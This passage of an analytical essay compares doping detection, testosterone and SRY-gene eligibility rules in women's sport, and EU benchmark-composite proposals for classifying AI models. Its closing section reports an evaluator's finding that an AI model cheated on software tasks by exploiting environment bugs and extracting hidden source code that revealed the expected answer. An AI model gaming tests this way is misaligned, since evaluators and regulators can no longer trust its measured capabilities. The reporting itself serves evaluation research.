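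The 50% haematocrit limit could flag clean athletes and miss dopers. Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić (2024), in *Athlete biological passport*, cite research in which 10.4% of elite male rowers had a natural haematocrit above 51%. Dopers could adjust their doses to stay just below 50%, which left an athlete with a natural level of 42% a lot of room to cheat.

In 2008, cycling's world governing body led the introduction of a replacement, the Athlete Biological Passport, which the World Anti-Doping Agency adopted more widely from 2009. Unlike what it replaced, the Passport uses several blood measurements together and compares athletes mainly with their own past results.

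One of its composites, the OFF-score, uses haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and reticulocytes, which are newly made red cells:

OFF-score = haemoglobin (g/L) − 60 × √(reticulocytes as a percentage of red cells)

After a transfusion, or once an athlete stops taking EPO, haemoglobin stays high while the body makes fewer new red blood cells. Suppose an athlete normally has 150 g/L of haemoglobin and 1% reticulocytes, for a score of 90. If a later sample shows 165 g/L and 0.4%, the score is 127. Both values are within the old upper limits of 175 g/L and 2%, but the combination is suspicious.

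An invented example shows what the athlete's own history adds. Suppose that haemoglobin averages 150 g/L among athletes, that personal averages vary around this with a standard deviation of 8, and that each athlete's readings vary around their personal average with a standard deviation of 5. For someone with no earlier samples, 99% of clean readings would fall between 126 and 174. After five samples averaging 140, the range for that athlete narrows to between 127 and 155. A reading of 160 is ordinary for athletes in general but above this athlete's range. A rise of 15 g/L has a separation (d′) of about 1.6 against the whole group and 2.8 against the athlete's own record. The laboratory still measures only haemoglobin, but the history removes most of the overlap caused by natural differences between people.

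*The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* reports that laboratories collect more than 30,000 samples a year, and that the software flags a result that natural variation would produce at most 1% of the time. If nearly all the samples came from clean athletes, a single marker could produce about 300 false flags a year. A flag is therefore only grounds for suspicion, and three experts review the profile, along with information about illness, blood donation and time at altitude, before anyone calls it evidence of doping.

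Allowing for such explanations widens the range that counts as natural variation, which makes very small doses harder to detect, as Dragčević and colleagues note. An AI evaluator comparing successive versions of a model would have a harder problem, because developers change their models on purpose, so a difference from earlier versions isn't suspicious in itself.

### A benchmark composite for the EU

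The most detailed plan for combining AI markers comes from Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, one of the expert studies that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published. It would replace or supplement training compute with results on several benchmarks. The worked example uses four:

- MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects;
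- GPQA-diamond, a set of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour each;
- the hardest of the five levels of MATH, a set of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs.

The full proposal adds two tests in which a model works as an agent on longer programming and machine-learning tasks.

To choose the weights, Hobbhahn and colleagues collected results for 33 models and applied principal component analysis. This technique first puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. It then finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. Here it accounted for 69% of the variation in the scores, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. With each benchmark result written as a proportion between 0 and 1, the formula is

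score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The four benchmarks contribute almost equally. GPQA has the largest multiplier because models differed less on it, so each point counts for more.

The example sets the cut-off at the score of a reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is 0.993 (the rounded weights above give 0.977). Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, meet the cut-off. The choice of GPT-4o was only an illustration, and Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote that a stronger model would already have been more realistic by July 2025. With o1-preview as the reference, only two of the 33 would have qualified.

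The 69% describes benchmark scores, not risk. Wald and colleagues fitted their weights to pregnancies with known outcomes, and one of the Passport's composites was trained on samples from doped and clean athletes. Principal component analysis uses no such labels, so it finds how models differ whether or not the difference is related to danger. Using it is defensible for the EU's purpose, since the Act's standard is also a comparison between models. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether the method is suitable for classifying models as a systemic risk.

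The 69% also implies that the benchmarks overlap a good deal in what they measure. If all four were equally correlated, the correlation would be about 0.59, close to the value at which a second test added little in the invented population. Four tests with this correlation within each group would separate the groups only about 20% better than one test, whereas four uncorrelated tests would separate them twice as well as one.

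### Stable rankings and unstable classes

Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.942, just 0.051 below the cut-off. That gap corresponds to about 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or about three of its 198 questions. The standard error of a GPQA score near 42% is about 3.5 points, or seven questions, so chance differences in which questions were asked could easily determine whether Mistral had to meet the duties for the most advanced models.

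Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how robust their method is by adding random noise to the results, removing benchmarks, and removing models. Each time, they compared the new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models stays in the same order and falls as pairs swap places. Tau was 0.97 with noise of 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark, at least 0.91 when any one benchmark was removed, and 0.80 to 0.88 when only two benchmarks were left. They concluded that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, although they call the analysis preliminary.

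A stable ranking doesn't prove that models near the line stay in the same class. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so if only GPT-4o and Mistral Large swapped places, tau would still be 0.996, but Mistral's legal position would change. The noise of 2.5 points typically moves a model's composite score by about 0.13, which is two and a half times Mistral's distance below the line. With the line fixed at 0.993, that much noise would lift Mistral over it about 35% of the time. Four models other than GPT-4o score within 0.26 of the line, which is twice that typical movement. A better check would count how often each model changes class, which would show how wide an undecided band the composite needs.

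Poor elicitation was a worse problem in the data than noise. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked 31st of 33, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it is based on, ranked fifth. R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer, and it scored 7% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test set-up was broken for this model and that a real system would need much more rigour. The case still illustrates the same weakness as a wrongly dated pregnancy, because poor elicitation lowered all four markers together.

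The proposed tiered testing could hide such a failure. To save money, a model would take MMLU-Pro first, and a score below 65% would end the process. Models that continued would take GPQA and MATH, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%, and only the remaining models would take the expensive agent tests. In the example data, the first step would end testing for 19 of the 33 models, and no later step would drop any of the nine that reach the line. But one of the 19 is R1, with a score of 50%, and nobody would have had a reason to look at it again.

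For the second tier, the proposal also doesn't make clear whether one low score is enough to release a model or whether both scores must be low. Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model each fall short on one benchmark and pass the other, so their treatment depends on the answer.

### Generality, safety tests and numbers of users

The composite's four benchmarks all measure roughly the same thing. Other studies in the Joint Research Centre's collection propose indicators that differ more from one another.

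Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, address the earlier legal question of whether a model is "general-purpose" at all. They would score each model separately in four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model's score in each domain is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. On their proposed scale, about one person in 1,000 could solve a level 3 task.

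A regulator could then average the four scores or require a minimum in each. The kind of average matters if a profile is uneven. A model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an ordinary (arithmetic) mean of 4, but its harmonic mean, which penalises low values heavily, is 2.5. Most real profiles were more even. GPT-4o, for example, had an arithmetic mean of 3.90 and a harmonic mean of 3.84.

The position of the cut-off mattered far more than the choice of average. Whichever average the regulator uses, eight of the 15 models tested reach 3.5, four reach 4.0 and one reaches 4.5. Burden and colleagues suggest that 4.0 fits people's intuitions and give GPT-4o as an example of a model it captures. But by their own figures, GPT-4o falls just short of 4.0, while a much smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 passes. They also found that requiring models to pass in all four domains instead of three could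 change the status of several models, and they favour some tolerance for a single weak domain.

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes pairing capability scores with tests of harmful behaviour. A very capable model isn't necessarily dangerous, and a less capable one might still help with a cyberattack or manipulate its users. Safety benchmarks try to measure harmful behaviour directly, for example by checking whether a model answers requests for dangerous information. Their scores should be less closely tied to general ability than scores on another mathematics test, so they could do more to separate the groups.

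To keep costs down, however, Vanschoren would give the full safety tests mainly to models that pass a capability screen. That comes close to a "both" rule, but finding weaker models that are still dangerous calls for an "either" rule. The plan partly makes up for this with cheap early checks for manipulation and loss of control, and with full tests for any model intended for high-risk uses. But a weaker model that could help with a biological attack would not get the full tests if it showed neither warning sign and had no declared high-risk use.

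Safety benchmarks are also less mature than capability benchmarks, as Vanschoren acknowledges. Many of them measure whether a model refuses a request, which partly reflects its safeguards. Since safeguards don't affect a model's class under the Act, a regulator would have to separate the model's capabilities from what it has been trained to refuse.

Another study for the Joint Research Centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes counting users. A slight political or cultural bias in a chatbot does little harm in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions. According to the study, such harms are less severe than those from the most capable models but are almost certainly already under way.

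Companies that offer a model would report each month how many people had sent it more than a set number of requests. The cut-off would probably be in the millions of people, far above the 10,000 business users in Annex XIII. The count would be rough, because a customer who connects an app to the model may serve thousands of people. The app's operator would therefore have to report too, and some people would be counted twice.

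A safety test gives further evidence of whether a model is dangerous, whereas a user count relates to a different target condition, harm through scale of use. If the two were added into one score, a dangerous model with few users could fall below the cut-off. It makes more sense to cover any model that meets either criterion, though this would bring in widely used models that are far from the most advanced, and duties such as protecting a model from theft would not address harms such as bias.

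### A composite still needs a cut-off

One objection to combining indicators is that the composite score is still a single number that needs a cut-off. Prenatal screening has this problem too. In the studies that *Beyond Trisomy 21* reviewed, the cut-off for a positive result for another chromosomal condition, trisomy 18, ranged from a risk of 1 in 100 to 1 in 300 for the same type of combined test.

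The objection is correct, but it matters less as the separation (d′) grows. With a limit of 5% on each error, the undecided band contains 31% of harmless models when d′ is 2 and 15% when it is 2.5, so fewer developers have a reason to care exactly where the line is. If the second test has a correlation of 0.6 with the first, however, the band still contains 30%, and the regulator has a more complicated rule with almost no benefit.

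### Peaks that an average hides

A more serious problem is that in a sum, weakness in one area can cancel strength in another. If evaluators average results across five hazardous fields, a model three standard deviations above the mean in virology and average in everything else gets 0.6. A model 0.7 standard deviations above the mean in every field ranks higher, though the first may be the one that could help someone start an epidemic. The harmonic mean would make this worse because it gives uneven profiles lower scores, which is reasonable for judging whether a model is general but backwards for judging whether it is dangerous.

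Flagging a model for a high score in any field avoids the problem but produces more false alarms. If each of five unrelated tests has a specificity of 95%, about 23% of harmless models (about 215 of the 950) will fail at least one. To keep the overall specificity at 95%, each test needs a specificity of about 99%. For models dangerous in only one field, where that field's test has a d′ of 2, the stricter cut-off reduces the test's sensitivity from 64% to 37%.

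The better rule depends on whether dangerous abilities rise together across fields. If they do, a weighted sum makes good use of many weak signals. If a model can be dangerous in one field and mediocre in others, each field needs its own cut-off, and the regulator needs tests accurate enough to support a strict one. For the gravest harms, the second assumption is safer, because an attacker needs the model to be dangerous in just one field.

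### Judgement that outsiders can't check

Instead of using a formula, a regulator can ask experts to consider all the evidence. They can notice that a model ran out of tokens, or that an athlete had just given blood. But an outsider can't easily tell whether they would have reached the same verdict about another model or athlete. The Commission has this kind of freedom under Annex XIII, which lists criteria without assigning them weights.

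The Passport has led to such disputes. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* argues the case of a banned athlete with 43 valid samples. Two of his haemoglobin readings and two of his reticulocyte readings fell outside his personal range, but none fell outside the normal range for the population. A legal blood donation explained one of the haemoglobin readings, and his side offered medical explanations for the other three. The article is advocacy, so it can't settle whether he doped. But it illustrates a difficulty with adding markers and samples, which is that more odd readings turn up by chance and both sides have more room to explain them. A clean athlete with 43 samples, each judged on two unrelated markers at a specificity of 99%, has a 58% chance of at least one false flag.

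Anti-doping authorities responded to complaints about inconsistency by standardising what they could. In the Passport's early years, laboratories had to discard 5–8% of disputed samples, according to Dragčević and colleagues. The World Anti-Doping Agency then set rules for how testers collect, transport and analyse blood, and required laboratories to use the same type of analyser. The experts still use their judgement, but only after a published procedure has produced the numbers.

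AI regulators could copy that division of labour. They could publish the indicators, the test conditions and the score that triggers a review, and leave experts to decide whether a particular result has an innocent explanation or comes from a broken test. Experts would have to give written reasons for departing from the score. They would need the power to depart from it in both directions, because a review limited to high scores would have missed the mistake with DeepSeek-R1.

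## How far the groups overlap: the testosterone dispute in sport

Choosing between the four positions is easier when people agree how large the overlap is, but in women's sport they disagree. Sports federations have used testosterone, a hormone that builds muscle and raises haemoglobin, to decide who may compete against women. Some researchers found both men and women across the whole range of testosterone levels, while others found a gap between the sexes so wide that it would hardly matter where in the gap a cut-off was placed.

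The dispute mostly concerns women with *differences of sex development* (DSDs), rare conditions in which chromosomes, reproductive organs and hormones don't follow the usual male or female pattern. Some of these women grew up as girls but have XY chromosomes, internal testes and as much testosterone as a typical man. The marker is blood testosterone, measured in nanomoles per litre (nmol/L), and the target condition is the physical advantage that comes from male development.

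### One hormone, two pictures

The evidence for a large overlap comes from GH-2000, a European project to develop a test for growth-hormone doping. Its researchers took blood from elite athletes in 15 sports and later measured other hormones in 693 of them, 454 men and 239 women. Sönksen (2020), in *Hyperandrogenism*, reported "a complete overlap between men and women", although their averages clearly differed. About one man in six had testosterone below the normal male range, and about one woman in seven had testosterone above the normal female range.

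When the project's results appeared, athletics had a testosterone limit of 10 nmol/L for women. In *Why do endocrine profiles in elite athletes differ between sports?*, Sönksen, Holt and colleagues (2018) applied that limit to the athletes with usable results. Of the 445 men, 113 (25.4%) were below it, and of the 231 women, 11 (4.8%) were above it.

Two reviews of other research reached the opposite conclusion. Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Large divergence in testosterone concentrations between men and women*, found that the bottom of the testosterone range for healthy men is more than four times the top of the range for healthy women. Handelsman, Hirschberg and Bermon (2018), in *Circulating Testosterone as the Hormonal Basis of Sex Differences in Athletic Performance*, found a similar gap.

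| Source | People | Method | Women (nmol/L) | Men (nmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sönksen and colleagues | Elite athletes, just after competing | Immunoassay | 4.8% above 10 | 25.4% below 10 |
| Clark and colleagues | Healthy adults | Mass spectrometry | 0.4 to 2.0 | 8.8 to 30.9 |
| Handelsman and colleagues | Healthy adults, mostly under 40 | Mass spectrometry | 0 to 1.7 | 7.7 to 29.4 |

The difference is easier to judge as a separation (d′), which was 2 in the invented population of AI models. If the GH-2000 athletes followed two equally wide bell curves, the shares above and below 10 nmol/L would imply a separation of about 2.3. Clark and colleagues' ranges, which cover the middle 95% of each group, imply a separation of about 8 if the logarithms of the levels follow bell curves. A cut-off of 5 nmol/L would then misplace about one healthy man in 10,000 and even fewer healthy women.

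### Why the measurements disagree

Part of the explanation is the assay, the laboratory method that measures the hormone. An immunoassay uses antibodies that bind to testosterone but can also bind to similar molecules. Mass spectrometry identifies molecules more specifically. Handelsman and colleagues cite research in which the lower limit of the normal range for healthy young men varied from 7.3 to 12.6 nmol/L depending on the immunoassay. The same man could therefore fall below 10 nmol/L with one company's test and above it with another's.

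Immunoassays are even less reliable at the low levels typical of women. The GH-2000 assay had an imprecision of 20% at 1.5 nmol/L, or about 0.3 nmol/L. Random error of that size is far too small to raise a woman's reading from 1.5 to 10 nmol/L. Assay error may explain some of the women's results that were slightly above the normal range, but it could explain the 11 highest only if the assay measured a lot of another hormone as testosterone.

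The timing of the samples matters more for the men, whose testosterone usually peaks in the morning. The researchers took blood within two hours of the end of each athlete's event, whatever the time of day. Months of hard training can also lower testosterone. Sönksen and colleagues cite a study of young soldiers whose levels fell when they exercised to exhaustion and recovered after rest and sleep, but they doubt that the event itself had much effect on the athletes' levels.

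The assay doesn't seem to fully explain the low levels in male athletes, either. Researchers using mass spectrometry at the athletics world championships found low free testosterone, the part not bound to proteins in the blood, in 101 of 795 men. The reviews' male ranges may therefore describe healthy men in general better than they describe mid-season athletes.

Doping could have raised or lowered some of the results. A man who has recently stopped taking anabolic steroids can have very little testosterone, because his body has cut its own production. A woman who takes testosterone will have too much. Sönksen suspected that one of the 11 women had taken it, because she had low levels of the hormone that triggers testosterone production. All the volunteers had signed a statement that they didn't dope, but the researchers couldn't rule out doping.

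The most important difference is who counts as a member of each group. Sönksen thought the other ten women had androgen insensitivity, a DSD in which the cells of a person with XY chromosomes respond weakly or not at all to testosterone. He inferred this from their hormone levels, without genetic tests. The two reviews exclude such women from the female range because their ranges are meant to describe healthy men and women without these conditions.

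According to Sönksen and colleagues, researchers who surveyed 849 women at the 2011 athletics world championships made the same choice, removing five women suspected of doping and five with an XY DSD before analysing the hormone levels. The researchers estimated that about 7 in 1,000 of the athletes had an XY DSD, while the share of GH-2000 women with testosterone above 10 was nearly seven times as high. GH-2000 included only 231 women, so its figure could plausibly be anything from 2% to 8%. Even 2% would be well above 0.7%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

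Supporters of the athletics rule disputed the GH-2000 conclusions early on. *The regulations about eligibility for women with hyperandrogenism* (Ritzén, Ljungqvist and colleagues, 2015), a rebuttal, called the rule well founded. Its eight authors included Bermon, who worked for the athletics federation, and Hirschberg; both later wrote the review with Handelsman. Their position gave them a stake in the answer, but mass spectrometry is still the better method.

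The wide gap is therefore the better estimate for healthy men and women, but the GH-2000 data suggest it may not apply to everyone who enters a race. Two teams of AI evaluators could likewise report different overlaps for the same benchmark if only one team excluded models that are hard to classify.

### Which groups the rule has to separate

According to Healio's *Marked, bimodal distribution of testosterone between genetic males, females*, Clark and colleagues wrote that there is "no continuum" of testosterone levels from normal women to normal men. That is a strong argument for testosterone as a marker of sex in the general population. But a federation, which can tell most men from most women without a blood test, needs to know which athletes entering women's events have the advantage of male development.

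Testosterone level is a much weaker marker of whether an athlete benefits from the hormone. In the studies that Clark and colleagues reviewed, individual levels measured by immunoassay ranged from 3.6 to 47.2 nmol/L in people with 5-alpha reductase deficiency, a DSD in which the body responds to testosterone, and from 4.8 to 68.3 nmol/L in people with androgen insensitivity. People with complete androgen insensitivity get no physical benefit from testosterone, but their levels didn't differ from those of people with the partial form, so no cut-off could separate the athletes who benefit from those who don't.

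The athletics federation's first testosterone rule, in 2011, exempted women with complete androgen insensitivity, whatever their testosterone level. Handelsman and colleagues also support this exemption, because testosterone in the male range has none of its usual effects on these women.

A cut-off just above the normal female range could catch women with polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), which often raises testosterone slightly. PCOS affects 6–10% of women of reproductive age and is more common among elite athletes. To find a cut-off that would spare these women, Handelsman and colleagues pooled 16 sets of results, with an average of 1.69 nmol/L and a standard deviation of 0.87. They calculated that fewer than one in 10,000 women with PCOS would exceed 5 nmol/L.

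That estimate is probably too optimistic. It assumes a bell curve and average variation, but the largest set, with 1,159 women, had an average of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 1.44. The same calculation for that set alone puts about one woman in 40 above 5. Clark and colleagues also found individual levels of up to 5.5 in women with PCOS. The true share above 5 is likely small, but a rule based only on testosterone would need a way to clear these women.

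### Whether testosterone predicts the advantage

Even if men's and women's testosterone levels didn't overlap at all, they wouldn't show how much an athlete gains from testosterone. That question decided the case of Dutee Chand, an Indian sprinter who was 18 when officials told her in July 2014 that her "male hormone" levels were too high. She refused treatment to lower them, writing that her body produced the hormone naturally and that she had not doped or cheated. She took her case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which settles disputes between athletes and federations.

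In *Dutee Chand v. Athletics Federation of India* (2015), the court found the rule discriminatory on its face because it restricted some women for a natural trait and no man had to take an equivalent test. The federation therefore had to prove that the restriction was necessary and proportionate.

According to the published summary of the award, the panel accepted that testosterone levels differ greatly between typical men and women and that testosterone is the best indicator of the difference in their performance. It also found no proof that natural testosterone works differently from testosterone taken as a drug. *Challenging the principle of "No presumption of advantage"* (2026) says the panel rejected testosterone as a criterion because men's and women's levels overlap, but the summary doesn't support that account.

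The federation hadn't shown how large the advantage was. Its rule assumed that a woman with testosterone in the male range, whose body responds to it, has an advantage over other women about as large as men's. If she gained only 1%, her advantage might be no greater than those that sport already accepts, such as unusual height. The panel suspended the rule for up to two years to let the federation find evidence on the "quantitative relationship" between testosterone and performance (Infobae, *cas suspends the iaaf hyperandrogenism regulations*, 2021).

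Bermon and his colleague Pierre-Yves Garnier published such evidence in 2017. According to The Sports Integrity Initiative, a website that covers sports governance, they analysed 2,127 performances by men and women at the 2011 and 2013 world championships. They divided the women in each event into thirds by free testosterone. The highest third did significantly better than the lowest in the 400 metres, 400 metres hurdles, 800 metres, hammer throw and pole vault, but not in the 100 metres, Chand's main event.

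In those five events, the advantage was between 1.8% and 4.5%. But Sönksen and colleagues point out that the women with less testosterone did better in nine of the 21 events. Critics also objected that with so many comparisons, some results will be significant by chance. With 21 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, one false alarm is likely, but five or more would occur in only about one in 300 studies. Chance is therefore a weak explanation for the five results, provided the data are sound.

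Roger Pielke, Ross Tucker and Erik Boye obtained the data for four events and compared them with official results. In each event, roughly a sixth to a third of the entries were faulty. The faults included athletes who appeared more than once, duplicated times, and times that matched no official result. Pielke, who was an unpaid expert witness in a later case, said in remarks quoted by The Sports Integrity Initiative that the three had identified the flaws "long before" the case began.

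In 2018, Bermon and colleagues dropped 230 observations, corrected some errors and ran a new analysis on the remaining 1,102 women. The third with the most testosterone still did better by 2.1% in the 400 metres, 2.9% in the 400 metres hurdles and 2.1% in the 800 metres. They acknowledged that these differences were much smaller than the 10–12% gap between elite men and women, and that the study had never compared ordinary women with women whose testosterone was in the male range. In a formal correction in 2021, Bermon and Garnier acknowledged that their 2017 study was exploratory and gave no confirmatory evidence that testosterone caused the better results.

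The study therefore can't show how much a woman with an XY DSD gains. The weak correlation doesn't show that testosterone is unimportant either, because everyone in the sample was fast enough to reach a world championship. Those with less testosterone probably had other strengths that made up for it. Similarly, a short player has to be exceptionally good at something else to get into a professional basketball team, so a weak correlation between height and performance among professionals wouldn't show that height is unimportant.

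Changing one person's testosterone gives better evidence of its effect than comparing different champions. Sönksen, who opposes the limits, accepts that women perform better when they take testosterone as a drug, but doubts that differences in natural levels have the same effect. Handelsman and colleagues reply that the molecule is the same and that its effects depend on how much is in the blood. They also report that athletes with naturally high levels get slower when treated to lower those levels, and recover when the treatment stops.

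Side effects of hormone treatment could also explain that pattern. Caster Semenya, a South African 800-metre runner, was slower when she returned to competition in 2010 after hormone treatment. According to the Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland's *Mokgadi Caster Semenya case*, she blamed the side effects. Performance can drop because of lower testosterone, feeling ill, or both, and a few athletes' race times aren't enough to tell which.

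### From 10 nmol/L to 2.5

In 2018 the athletics federation, now called World Athletics, announced a new limit of 5 nmol/L instead of trying to restore the suspended rule. Athletes would have to stay below the new limit for six months. It covered only events from 400 metres to the mile and only women with certain DSDs whose bodies respond to testosterone.

| Year | Sport | Rule for the women's category |
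|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Athletics | Testosterone below 10 nmol/L in all events |
| 2015 | Athletics | Court suspends the 2011 rule |
| 2018 | Athletics | Below 5 for six months, from 400 metres to the mile |
| 2023 | Athletics | Below 2.5 for two years, in all events |
| 2025 | Athletics | One-off test for the SRY gene |
| March 2026 | Olympic Games | One-off test for the SRY gene |
| July 2026 | Women's tennis tour | One-off test for the SRY gene |

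The new rule covered the 1,500 metres and the mile, where the 2017 study had found no significant effect, and left out the hammer throw and pole vault, where it had found one.

Semenya challenged the rule and lost. In *Mokgadi Caster Semenya v. International Association of Athletics Federations* (2019), the Court of Arbitration for Sport considered the rule's scientific basis and whether requiring treatment with oral contraceptives was proportionate. Two of the three panel members found the rule discriminatory but justified. They accepted that women with the DSDs it covered had a significant advantage over other women.

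The panel still had doubts about how the rule would work in practice. *CAS Executive Summary 5794* suggests that the panel's view could change unless the rule was applied with "constant attention" to fairness. The panel worried that an athlete's testosterone might rise above 5 nmol/L even if she took her treatment as instructed. People near an IQ cut-off face a similar risk because of the score's standard error, but a runner can lose her right to compete because of a change in her body that she can't control.

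Switzerland's Supreme Court rejected Semenya's appeal in 2020, and she took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. On 10 July 2025, its Grand Chamber ruled by 15 votes to 2 that Switzerland had violated her right to a fair hearing, because the Swiss judges hadn't examined her case rigorously enough. The court didn't decide whether the testosterone limit was discriminatory, because it held that her discrimination complaints fell outside Switzerland's jurisdiction.

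By then, World Athletics had already lowered the limit to 2.5 nmol/L. A cut-off that low only makes sense if officials first decide which athletes it applies to. In Handelsman and colleagues' pooled figures for women with PCOS, 2.5 nmol/L is less than one standard deviation above the average. If those levels followed a bell curve, about one in six of these women would exceed the limit. World Athletics avoided flagging them by applying the limit only to athletes with certain DSDs, so the rule used a hormone test only after a diagnosis.

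Lowering the limit also didn't address a more basic objection to measuring current testosterone. *Governing transgender athletes in global sport* (2026) explains that the male advantage comes from long exposure to the hormone, not from its level on one day. Handelsman and Bermon (2025), in *Biology and Management of Male‐Bodied Athletes in Elite Female Sports*, argue that even complete suppression after male puberty leaves a lasting physical advantage. If they are right, an athlete could pass at 2.5, or at any lower limit, and still have the advantage the rule was meant to detect.

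### A test with two possible results

Federations have since moved to a marker that doesn't change, the SRY gene. It usually sits on the Y chromosome and starts the development of testes about six weeks into an embryo's growth. Laboratories can detect it in saliva, blood or a cheek swab.

World Athletics introduced the test in September 2025. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) adopted it on 26 March 2026 for all women's events at the Olympic Games and its other competitions. According to Republic World's *International Olympic Committee Bans Transgender Women From Female Events* (2026), a negative result normally settles an athlete's eligibility for life. A positive result excludes her unless she has complete androgen insensitivity or another rare DSD that prevents her from benefiting from testosterone.

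The Women's Tennis Association followed in July with a mandatory one-time genetic sex test. Players who test positive have a further medical evaluation before the association decides whether they are eligible, according to IANS's *WTA mandates one-time genetic sex testing for women's tour eligibility* (2026). The test replaced a rule that let transgender women play if they had kept their testosterone below 2.5 nmol/L for two years.

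A gene test gives a positive or negative result, not a score on which men and women can overlap, so nobody has to choose a cut-off. But the people who test positive still include some with the advantage and some without it. The 1996 Atlanta Olympics were an early example. According to The Citizen's opinion column *IOC turns to SRY gene testing to define women athletes*, officials tested all 3,387 female athletes for the SRY gene, and eight tested positive, or about one in 420. Seven had androgen insensitivity and one had another condition, and officials cleared all eight to compete.

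Judged by the officials' own decisions, the test had a positive predictive value of zero. The value might be higher under the current Olympic rule, because an athlete with partial insensitivity might not be eligible, though one with complete insensitivity still would be. The IOC has changed the target condition, so the eight results that counted as false alarms in 1996 could be a mixture of correct and incorrect flags in 2026.

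Partial insensitivity is again a matter of degree, since testosterone may have almost no effect on one athlete with the condition and a substantial effect on another. Handelsman and colleagues say that no standard laboratory test measures how well the faulty receptor works, and they recommend deciding case by case, mainly from how far the body has developed male characteristics. The doctor must then choose a cut-off on a continuous range, using measurements less precise than a testosterone test.

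The gene test and the testosterone limit also flag different people. Women with XX chromosomes and untreated congenital adrenal hyperplasia, which makes the adrenal glands produce too much testosterone, can have levels in the male range, so they could exceed the 2011 limit but would normally pass a gene test. A transgender woman who has lowered her testosterone could have met the old tennis rule but would fail the new test. Replacing the testosterone limit with the gene test changed which kind of advantage counts, as well as how federations detect it.

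### The arguments over gene screening

The IOC's main reason is the size of the male advantage. The Indian Express' *How sex test using saliva or cheek swab will determine a woman's* reports that the IOC's policy puts this advantage at 10–12% in most running and swimming events, more than 20% in most throwing and jumping events, and sometimes more than 100% in events that depend on explosive power. IOC president Kirsty Coventry said that "even the smallest margins" can decide an Olympic event and that in some sports it would be unsafe for "biological males" to compete against women.

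The IOC also argues that the SRY gene is highly accurate evidence of male development, and that a single swab is less intrusive than other methods. It is less intrusive than the physical inspections some athletes once had to undergo. The IOC promises counselling and medical advice, and recommends early testing so that athletes know whether they can enter women's events before they commit years to a sport. Athletes who test positive may still enter men's and open events.

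These reasons are strongest for athletes who have gone through male puberty and responded normally to testosterone. They are weaker for women with DSDs, because the percentages compare typical men with typical women and don't show how much an athlete who is partly insensitive to testosterone gains from it. The Chand panel identified much the same gap in the evidence in 2015.

Andrew Sinclair, whose team discovered the SRY gene in 1990, is among the critics. In Down To Earth's *A gene hurdle* (2026), he says that using the gene "to establish biological sex is wrong", because chromosomes, reproductive organs and hormones all play a part. A person with a faulty copy of the gene, for example, may never develop testes. This is a good objection to defining sex by the gene, but a weaker one to the IOC's claim that the gene is strong evidence of male development, as long as doctors reliably identify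 the exceptions.

According to interACT's *Medical consensus builds against "sex testing" in sports* (2026), the American Medical Association opposes hormone limits, mandatory sex testing and rules that could pressure athletes into unwanted treatment. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics also opposes sex testing. interACT, which campaigns for young people with DSDs, believes that every rule based on a single physical characteristic is harmful and unscientific and violates privacy.

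The test raises ethical problems even if it is accurate. An athlete may refuse it, but then she can't compete at the Olympics, so her consent isn't entirely free. She may learn that she has a difference of sex development, and perhaps that she is infertile, from a test she took only to compete. If others find out, she may have to explain an intimate medical condition in public. At the rate found at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, officials would test about 420 women for each one they flag, and men face no equivalent test.

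A hormone limit pressures some healthy women to take medicine to compete. A rule based on a genetic marker removes that pressure, because drugs can't change an athlete's genes, but it also leaves athletes who fail the test no way to become eligible. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, called hormone limits more inclusive because athletes with DSDs could compete after treatment, which he thought carried no unreasonable risk. Chand saw the same treatment as an invasive and possibly irreversible condition for continuing her career.

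The IOC has told individual sports to adopt its policy, and athletics, boxing and tennis already use the gene test. Opposition has continued, and in November 2026 Silva reported that a French minister was against genetic testing of female athletes (*Ministra da França é contra testes genéticos em atletas do sexo feminino*).

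## Whether an AI score can carry a release decision

An AI model's score depends on how testers run and mark the test as well as on the model, so there is no fixed value for a better test to get closer to. Testosterone readings also vary between laboratories, but every blood sample contains a definite amount of the hormone, and a better assay gets closer to it. If test conditions can move the same model across a cut-off, whoever chooses those conditions may have more power over its release than whoever chooses the cut-off.

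### Three time horizons for one model

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

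| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempt discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

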